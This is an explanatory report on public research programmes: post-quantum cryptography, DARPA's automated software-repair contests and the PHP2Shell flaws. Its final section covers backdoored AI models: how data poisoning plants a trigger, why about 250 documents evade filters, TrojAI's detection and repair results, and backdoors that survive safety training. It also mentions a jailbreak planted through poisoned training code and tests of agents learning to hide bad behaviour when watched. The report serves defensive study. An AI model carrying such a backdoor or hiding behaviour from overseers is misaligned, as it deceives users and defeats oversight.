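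Progress so far is uneven. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Signal and iMessage use it too. A few companies control the main browsers and messaging apps and can update them automatically, so one company's decision can protect hundreds of millions of people. Post-quantum signatures are used much less, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), although some systems have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA.

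Old equipment is harder to upgrade to post-quantum cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the people who run a military command system may have to keep equipment working for decades. The Cloudflare figure does not cover such systems or the internal networks of hospitals and banks.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased version of its model Claude. One proves that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems much more efficiently than cryptographers had thought. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems of this kind. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

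The attack does not break either standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Older attacks, which are also infeasible, need vastly fewer operations.

The result matters because of how the computation needed for an attack grows. The new method gains its advantage as the lattice's blocks become very large, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed at 256 and get more security by adding blocks. Ryan therefore advised existing users to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a worse mistake. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but does not know whether any improvement will work against the real standards. It also mentions separate attacks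 for ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of some problems. These attacks run only slightly faster than exponential time. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat. Even so, they brought forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

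*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected methods. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a cryptographer's reading of the government's warning, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Valsorda based this partly on the algorithms that the NSA still allowed for some purposes. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already named the same algorithms, so naming them again did not show that anything had changed. Both men still recommend migrating faster.

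NIST started work because of one threat and had a replacement ready when another appeared. That was partly luck, since the new weaknesses could have been in lattices. Developers commonly pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker must break both, but if elliptic curves turn out to be weak, the pair is only as strong as ML-KEM. CIRG recommends combining designs with different mathematical foundations, building systems that can change methods quickly, and standardising more alternatives even if they are slower.

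Being open about a defence is less risky before anyone relies on it. Researchers could publish their attacks during the contest because almost nobody was using the designs yet. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods because people everywhere still use the old cryptography.

### How far the method suits AI

Cryptographers define failure precisely. In a standard test, an attacker chooses two messages and the defender encrypts one of them, picked at random. The design fails if the attacker can identify which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time, using less computing power than breaking the design is supposed to take. Anyone can check a claimed break, so NIST did not have to settle arguments over whether SIKE was broken.

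Most defences against malicious AI have no such test. A bank may find a detector very useful if it catches 95 per cent of cloned voices, a success rate that would make a cipher worthless. The detector's score also depends on which voices the testers use. People can disagree about whether a model that should refuse to help criminals has given a harmful answer. A contest could still rank such defences against a fixed set of attacks, but winning would be little evidence of how well a defence would handle later attacks.

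The quantum threat was also easier to describe in advance. Shor had published his method 22 years before NIST's call, so designers knew which mathematical problems to avoid. Nobody has a comparable description of what AI models will be able to do in eight years, and a contest that took that long might produce defences against models that are already obsolete.

Some defences are closer to the cryptographic case. A camera can sign a photograph so that anyone can later check whether its contents have changed, and the check either passes or fails. The signature doesn't show whether the scene was staged. It also helps only if cameras, websites and viewers all use it, so here too most of the work would come after the invention.

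For less exact defences, a government could still borrow NIST's practice of publishing the designs, letting rivals attack them over several rounds and keeping a backup that works differently. It would probably need to keep testing the winning design and replace it more often. Funding only the contest would leave out the larger expense of installing the result in hospitals, banks and government offices.

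## Prize contests for automatic software repair

Public funding for software security came after an attack, unlike NIST's contest, which began years before anyone could carry out the attack it was meant to prepare for.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers on a network. It copied itself so often that many machines became too slow to use, though it destroyed no files. By a common estimate it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris said he had meant no harm, but a jury convicted him in 1990.

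Within about a day, researchers at Berkeley and MIT worked out how to stop the worm. Distributing the fix was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team. The team collected reports of flaws, passed them to software makers and published warnings. Other countries later set up their own teams.

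DARPA was responding to the worm, so it could see what had gone wrong, and it could pay for an answer quickly and cheaply. The new team addressed the lack of coordination that the worm had exposed, but did much less about the faulty software that had let the worm in. People still had to find each flaw, write a fix and install it. DARPA did not announce a contest to automate that work until 2013.

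### The repair cycle

Suppose a hospital's booking program leaves room for a surname of 20 letters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and overwrites part of another patient's appointment. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to take control of the computer.

Repair starts with finding the flaw. One established method is fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. Language models can also review the code as a human would and flag places to check for flaws.

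Many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless, so the system then has to confirm that this one is real by producing an input that makes the program fail every time, in this case a long surname.

Next, the system writes a patch, which could either reject long surnames or make more room for them. Rejecting them would protect the appointments but turn some patients away. Finally, the system tests the patch by entering the long surname again and then running the program's ordinary tests to check that bookings still work.

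Testing is probably the weakest step, because tests cover only what somebody thought to check. A patch can pass them all and still break a report that a hospital runs once a year. This is one reason maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, usually want to read a patch before they accept it.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge required machines to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the 2015 qualifying round, the teams together found flaws in 99 of 131 test programs. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016, and DARPA gave each $750,000 to prepare.

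Programmers wrote the test programs specially for the contest, so no team could have seen them before. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that nobody else used, which made attacks from the contest useless against ordinary computers. But the results were a poor guide to performance on real software, which is much larger and messier.

In the final, each machine defended its own copies of the programs while trying to prove that its rivals' copies had flaws. For each program, DARPA multiplied three numbers:

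score = availability × security × evaluation.

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. The security score was 2 if no rival could break the program and 1 if any could. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals' copies the machine had broken.

Each machine's score multiplied its marks for availability, security and breaking rivals' copies of the program. A patch that stopped an attack but halved the program's availability was therefore no better than leaving the flaw in place and being attacked. If the machine broke no rival's copy, it scored 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 with the patch and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 without it. Installing any patch also took the program offline for a round, so each machine had to judge whether an attack was likely enough to justify the interruption.

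A machine called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, although it stopped working properly partway through. The next two teams won $1 million and $750,000. Mayhem then entered a contest against human hackers and finished last. Even so, the Defense Department awarded Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, a $45 million contract in 2020, so the challenge led to a product that a government wanted to buy.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

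DARPA announced a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023, by which time language models could write useful code. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest's design and results, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, which let them mark the entries against known answers. Because the software was real, the systems might also find flaws that nobody knew about.

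The prizes came to $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024). Seven small companies received $1 million each at the start, and the seven teams that got through the semifinal received $2 million each. That left $8.5 million for the top three in the final. Paying most of the money early helped teams that could not have afforded to work for two years and win nothing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave each finalist $50,000 in credit for their models. In return for the prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source.

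In the final, teams earned up to six points for a working patch and up to two for proof of a flaw, with fewer points for later submissions. They also earned points for judging whether a bug report was correct and for matching patches to flaws. Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results for all the teams combined:

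| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA corrected its figures for the final. It first announced that the teams had found 77 per cent of 70 planted flaws and patched 61 per cent, but later established that there had been only 63 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and an interview on its podcast give the old total. One passage in the corrected article mistakenly describes the 68 per cent patched as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, rather than of all 63. The teams patched 80 per cent of the 54 flaws they found.

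These totals overstate how well the individual systems performed, because a flaw counted if any of the seven teams found it. A hospital that installs one of the systems should expect it to catch fewer flaws.

The 18 real flaws are better evidence that the method works outside a contest, although maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all for Java. Memory errors like the one in the booking program are most common in C, so the lack of C patches is a weakness, although six cases are too few to prove much.

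DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be proving a flaw, patching one, judging a report or matching a patch to a flaw, so this is not the cost of a complete repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the computing cost of a single system, because the seven teams often repaired the same flaw, but it also leaves out salaries and prizes. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

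### What happened to the tools

Four of the seven finalists released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three agreed to release theirs later. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA also tracked how the teams worked with maintainers.

By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 pieces of software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid the whole sum, each flaw cost about $17,000, more than a hundred times the $152. Much of the difference probably pays for human work, such as checking results and persuading maintainers to accept them.

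Meanwhile, AI companies were building similar tools. Anthropic gave selected security researchers early access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest, now works with OpenAI to repair open-source software through a scheme called Patch the Planet. The company reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber took one day to build a fuzzing system for zlib, a widely used compression library, which used to take skilled researchers weeks.

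This makes it hard to judge how much difference the contest made. The companies would probably have built such tools without DARPA, since they could sell them. But the contest began before the models were good enough and gave teams like Trail of Bits two years of practice.

More tools also mean more work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes them as swamped with mostly useless AI-generated fixes. Google's free fuzzing service has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, admit that each one adds to maintainers' work. Google has therefore started to supply patches as well.

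### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. On 20 October 2026 its developers warned of two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, and published fixes the next day. The flaws had existed for years before security companies found them with the help of AI models, including some from Google and OpenAI. An attacker could use the flaws to read passwords from a web server's memory and, in some circumstances, to run programs on the server.

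The early warning gave website owners time to prepare, but it also alerted attackers that there was a flaw to find. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took websites offline, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). Some attackers already knew about the flaw, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts to exploit it came on 17 October, four days before the fixes.

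PHP's developers released fixes quickly, but only for version 8.2 and later. Roughly half of all PHP websites ran an older version, according to a researcher quoted in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Nobody had updated those sites in years, and their owners may have forgotten about them. Other organisations wanted to upgrade but had software that worked only with an old version, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026).

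The extent of the damage is less clear. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, told Information Age that the number of attempts rose into the millions soon after the announcement. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted only 1,187 internet addresses behind the attempts on the company's customers in the first five days. It found no mass exploitation, because no published attack worked reliably against PHP's default settings. Both accounts can be true if a few machines sent many requests and most failed. Some attacks did succeed. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. O'Reilly expected more cases to emerge, since investigators often take months to confirm a break-in.

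Website owners' one other option was to filter out suspicious requests before they reached PHP. CrowdSec, which sells such a filter, had one working nearly four hours before the official fix. Filters can miss a new version of an attack, so they are only a temporary defence.

The British government responded within days by announcing a National Cyber Shield and a centre to search for flaws, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). AI tools had already found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of Britain's public sector, so finding flaws may no longer be the hardest part.

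Patching too fast can also disrupt services. In November a series of failures in the United States grounded flights and interrupted banking and communications. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reported that officials had found no sign of an attack and pointed to patching instead. Several members of Congress went further and blamed the rush to fix flaws that AI had found, but nobody has published proof of this. DARPA's scoring in 2016 penalised disruptive patches, and one that interrupted a service could lose a team as many points as an attack.

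### Operation Patchlight and The Great Refactor

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published two proposals for public spending on software repair. The larger, *Operation Patchlight* (2025), would cost $2.4 billion over three years.

Of this, $1.4 billion would go to non-profit groups that find and fix flaws in open-source software, starting with $100 million in 2025 and reaching $1 billion in 2027. The money would pay for AI models to search the code, and for people to check the patches and talk to maintainers. An existing programme of this kind, Alpha-Omega, had received only a few million dollars.

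The other $1 billion would fund AI tools for the people who run computers in hospitals, power stations and other critical infrastructure. A hospital's tool would help its staff install each patch and suggest changes to any program that the patch might break. IFP argues that start-ups neglect these customers because they are scattered and short of money. In addition to the $2.4 billion, it wants AI companies to provide free or cheap use of their models, worth at least $1 billion a year for five years.

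This second part better addresses what went wrong with PHP. American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to figures that IFP cites. Finding flaws sooner will not help them much until they apply updates faster. The case for public money is also stronger for this part, since AI companies are already paying for some of the search for flaws in open-source software.

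IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes that a new non-profit organisation translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into the Rust language before 2030, alongside DARPA's TRACTOR programme. Rust prevents most memory errors, which make up around 70 per cent of the security flaws in programs written in C and C++. One of the flaws that the Morris worm used was a memory error, and the PHP flaws probably were too, since PHP itself is written in C.

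The project would cost about $100 million over five years. IFP suggests that the government pay $50 million to $75 million and that industry cover 30 to 40 per cent. It estimates savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. The expected saving for each memory error is therefore

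0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000.

Savings of $2 billion would require the code to contain about 74,000 memory errors. If those are 70 per cent of all flaws, the code must have roughly one flaw in every thousand lines, an assumption IFP does not list. Even on the more pessimistic assumption that attackers exploit only 0.1 per cent of flaws, the 74,000 errors would still cost about $580 million.

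But those savings depend on people using the translated code. IFP accepts that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software and that its plan does not directly solve this. A version of PHP in Rust would not have helped a website that had not updated since version 8.1. IFP also cites encouraging results from Android, where the share of security flaws that were memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent in six years. But Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, which is easier than replacing old code that other programs depend on.

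### The senators' letter

On 17 November 2026 two US senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, called for a "national cyber defense grand challenge". In a letter to the director of national intelligence, they asked for the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to organise it, cited the PHP flaws and suggested building on Operation Patchlight (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

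They want the challenge to show that AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and "effective protection". Shortening that time is a better goal than finding more flaws, or even writing more patches, because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. NIST would measure the results independently, including how reliable the fixes were. Measuring reliability would discourage the hurried patching that may have caused the November outages.

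The measure still needs careful definition. Suppose 90 per cent of hospitals install a fix in 2 days and the rest take 500. The median is 2 days and the average about 52, but an attacker can choose one of the slow hospitals. Reporting how many systems remain exposed after a week, a month and a year would be more useful. Officials would also have to decide whether a temporary filter counts as protection and when to start counting, since in the PHP case attacks began before the public announcement.

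The senators left the task force to set milestones and say what resources it would need. They did not propose a budget or mention prizes. A prize contest could work for a single hospital network or a group of federal websites, where judges can measure how long it takes to protect the systems. Grants seem better suited to paying thousands of small organisations to update old equipment.

### Whether repair tools favour attackers

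Anyone, including criminals, can download the systems that DARPA paid for. A program that finds and confirms a flaw does part of an attacker's work. Attackers can also skip the slow steps, since they need only one flaw they can exploit and don't care whether the victim's software runs properly afterwards. Even a published fix helps them, because it shows where the flaw was. A researcher told Greig that, with AI, most attackers can now turn that information into a working attack in less than an hour.

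Defenders reply that they can use the tools first. A software maker can search its own code before releasing it, and once it fixes a flaw, attackers cannot use that flaw against updated copies. Early access to new models extends this lead. IFP wants AI companies to give maintainers and other defenders access to each new generation before attackers get it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a "global surge" in AI-powered defence during what they described as a narrow "defenders' window". Some of those companies sell the tools they were recommending, though they may still be right about the timing.

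Withholding the tools would probably not have protected anyone for long, since attackers can already use general-purpose models. The weakness in the defenders' argument is that early access may not last long enough. Open-weight models are less than a year behind, so a hospital that takes 491 days to install an update will still be exposed when attackers catch up, though a browser that updates itself within days can benefit from even a few weeks' head start.

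The same repair tool can favour defenders of one system and attackers of another, depending on how quickly each system's owner can install a fix. Public money would help most with old hospital equipment and neglected websites. It could pay for testing and installing fixes, for filters to use until then, and for replacing or switching off systems that nobody can patch.

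## Research programmes on poisoned AI models

The tools in DARPA's repair contests look for mistakes in ordinary code. An AI model can carry a flaw that somebody planted, and an engineer cannot find it by reading the code, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. DARPA and IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, have both funded work on such tampering.

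### How poison gets into a model

Data poisoning means slipping misleading examples into a model's training data. If those examples share a feature, the model can learn to behave differently whenever that feature appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the feature is its trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that sorts soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model would pass its tests if none of the test pictures included a patch.

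An attacker can sometimes poison a model without breaking into a computer system, because developers train models on public web pages and code. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, users could then get round the model's safeguards (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

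Some kinds of poisoning need inside access. For example, an employee could poison the smaller, private datasets a company uses in the later stages of training. An attacker doesn't need inside access to poison an open-weight model, since they can plant a backdoor in a copy and upload it under a similar name.

Removing a backdoor from a model is harder than patching a program. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) pointed out that fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining and may make the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

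### Why checking the data rarely reveals it

In 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, although developers normally train larger models on more data. This means that a developer cannot dilute the poison by adding clean text.

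Banerjee and Aarne apply this finding to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or word pieces. The poisoned documents averaged 1,150 tokens each. If the other documents are about as long, the training data contains about 87 billion documents, and an inspector who read a million at random would have a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Automatic filters can check every document, but they would have to be extremely accurate. If a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker could still get 250 through by publishing 250,000, which would be less than 0.0003 per cent of the data. If the same filter wrongly discarded 1 per cent of the harmless documents, the developer would lose 870 million.

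Poisoned documents may also look harmless. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce, and the model still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In another, the training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the model trained on it learned both by generalising from other examples.

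The suggestion that 250 documents would poison a model of any size is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones. An outsider also cannot control whether a developer collects the documents or whether later training removes the behaviour they cause.

Even so, defenders cannot rely on spot checks. They can record where each batch of data came from, so they can trace a bad source later, and restrict who may change the private collections. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check that the model in use still matches it. This reveals whether someone has swapped in a poisoned copy, but finding poison that was there when the developer took the fingerprint requires examining the model itself.

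### GARD and deceptive inputs

DARPA's first large programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt mainly with a simpler attack, in which the attacker alters the model's inputs but not the model itself. When DARPA launched the programme in 2019, it gave the example of a stop sign with small alterations that a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted defences that would work against a wider range of attacks.

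Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams in DARPA's GARD programme, in what I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) called a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences, though this was the agency's assessment of its own work.

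The most reusable results were probably the testing tools. One is Armory, which DARPA describes as a test bed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and repeat the experiment under different conditions. Without a shared test bed, researchers can choose the attacks that their defence handles best. Armory uses an open-source library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD and also covers poisoning. In 2023 Musser and colleagues recommended public funding for such open-source security tools and test beds.

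### TrojAI's test rounds

IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme, TrojAI, in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme aimed to detect whether a finished model had a backdoor without seeing its training data, since many organisations get their models from someone else. IARPA added a second phase in 2022, ran the last test rounds in late 2024 and published a final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026.

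The evaluators, led by NIST, built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models recognised images, processed text, detected malicious software or steered simple game characters, and in the last year some were large language models. In each round, the research teams received practice models labelled as clean or poisoned and wrote a program to detect the poisoned ones. NIST then ran the program on hidden models, on a machine with no network connection, so that nobody could inspect them by hand.

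The early rounds came with a thousand or more practice models. Some later rounds came with one clean model and one poisoned model, which is closer to what a real buyer might have.

The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. IARPA had first used a measure that penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence instead of making them better at telling poisoned models from clean ones.

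### Two ways to find a backdoor

Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger. Suppose a model reads traffic signs. The detector takes ordinary pictures of stop signs, adds the same small patch to each and calculates how to change the patch's pixels to make the model more likely to answer "speed limit". It repeats this many times, then tries other pairs of signs. If one small patch makes the model read nearly every stop sign as a speed limit, the model probably has a backdoor, and the patch shows the buyer roughly what the trigger looks like.

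Checking a model for poisoning takes a lot of computing, especially if the model finds several objects in one picture, because there are many more combinations to try. Existing tools took 50 hours on average to check one such model, but IARPA allowed ten minutes. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying each possibility briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

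Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as their average and extreme values, without running the model. It compares them with the same statistics from models already labelled clean or poisoned. Many backdoors make the model put every picture that contains the trigger into a single category, so an unusually large total for the weights that lead to one category may be a sign of poisoning. Once researchers have trained a detector on these statistics, it can check a new model very quickly.

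Reese and colleagues give results for both methods in several rounds. The weight-analysis column shows the best version of one method, which looks for a simple dividing line between clean and poisoned weights:

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Finding objects, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
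| Game with fixed obstacles, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game with random obstacles, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The score of 0.56 is little better than guessing. The August 2022 round used two types of model and one collection of pictures, while the February 2023 round mixed several of each. The detector had probably learned what poisoned models look like within one family, which did not help much with others.

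Weight analysis also became less reliable as models grew. A large model with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can spread thinly among them and leave no clear trace. The method also needs many labelled models to learn from, and large models are expensive to make. The evaluators supplied 1,656 practice models for a text round in March 2021, but only 12 for the first round on large language models.

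Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. This supports research agencies' usual practice of paying competing teams to try different approaches.

### False alarms

Models can behave as if they had backdoors even when nobody has tampered with them, because they learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings from the air and has learned that schools have playing fields. It might mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. An enemy could exploit this by building a pitch.

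The evaluators looked for patches that would fool clean models and found some, though these were usually less reliable than planted triggers. They also tried to get simple agents to learn, without tampering, to hide bad behaviour when watched, which would be a case of loss of control. None of the agents did, but the evaluators could easily plant the same behaviour.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, where about half the models were poisoned. Suppose one in every 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, the detector would flag about 100 clean ones and, most likely, the poisoned one. A buyer could use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which to reject.

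### Large language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for text than for images. A program can make a pixel slightly darker and test whether that helps, but it cannot make a similarly small change to a word. It also cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁵ phrases of ten pieces.

Four teams achieved perfect scores in the language-model round of April 2024. The Purdue team did so by searching for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a particular sentence tends to give each next word an unusually high probability once it has the first. The team's program tried every word piece in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looked for these high probabilities.

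These scores are weak evidence that the detectors would catch a real attack. There were only 12 hidden models, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor in a model that millions of people use. The Purdue method would also probably miss a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, because the code would differ each time.

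The evaluators had also planted every language-model backdoor by training an existing model further, because training one from scratch cost too much. The rounds therefore did not test the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied, in which the poison is in the training data from the start.

Reese and colleagues, who ran the programme, conclude that the traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than the perfect scores do.

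IARPA designed TrojAI in 2019, when image recognition was the obvious place to start, and could not work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Partly because of this timing, the programme ended without covering speech, advanced reasoning models or agents that act on a user's behalf. It left public collections of clean and poisoned models, which other researchers can use to test new detectors.

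### Repairing a poisoned model

Throwing away an expensive model because of a backdoor is wasteful, so in its last year TrojAI also tested repairs. The score, called fidelity, multiplied the share of the trigger's success that a repair removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability that remained. If a repair cut the trigger's success from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity was

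0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

As in DARPA's 2016 contest, multiplying the marks meant that a team gained nothing from a repair that ruined the product.

The best method for image models scored above 0.9. For each new picture, it compared the activity inside the model with the activity that 300 clean pictures had produced, and corrected anything that looked wrong without changing the model's weights.

Language models were much harder to repair. The top score on a December 2024 leaderboard was 0.52, while the example program that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. Ordinary safety training may not help. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived it, and in which training a model on hostile inputs sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

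### SABER and military systems

DARPA asked for proposals for a newer programme, SABER, in March 2025. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so nobody knows how well the attacks would work in a real military operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists data poisoning among the threats, as well as model theft and physical patches that cause models to make mistakes.

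Unlike TrojAI, which funded detectors, SABER funds people to attack military systems. It is meant to create an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team will test self-guided aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop tools and techniques for this work.

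DARPA's SABER programme should show which laboratory attacks matter in the field. It concentrates on models that classify visual input, such as those that recognise vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) puts language models outside the programme's scope, so SABER will not fill the largest gap that TrojAI left.

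### The case for public money

Banerjee and Aarne use a standard division of computer security into confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping the system running) and integrity (keeping it free from unauthorised changes). They argue that the market protects availability well, because an outage immediately costs a company revenue, but that companies and governments both give integrity too little attention.

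They propose four things for the US government to do:

- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that AI companies use for training, and private specialists would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, taking part could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would set three levels of protection. The lowest would be for attackers with about ten people and up to $1 million, and the highest for states that can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into one operation.
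- **An information-sharing centre.** AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would warn one another about attacks, with legal protection so that companies which shared details did not break competition law.
- **New research programmes.** DARPA, IARPA or a similar agency would hire three programme managers, to work on detecting tampered models, securing the computers that train them, and using models safely when nobody can be sure they are clean.

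The test attacks have a precedent in a 1997 exercise, when a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The weaknesses the exercise exposed led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

One objection is that AI companies already have strong reasons to prevent tampering. A company that sold a poisoned model would lose customers, and one that found the poison late might have to repeat a very expensive training run. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies need to protect their reputations. Companies have also done some of the work themselves. Anthropic researchers helped produce the 250-document finding, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement to share information about threats.

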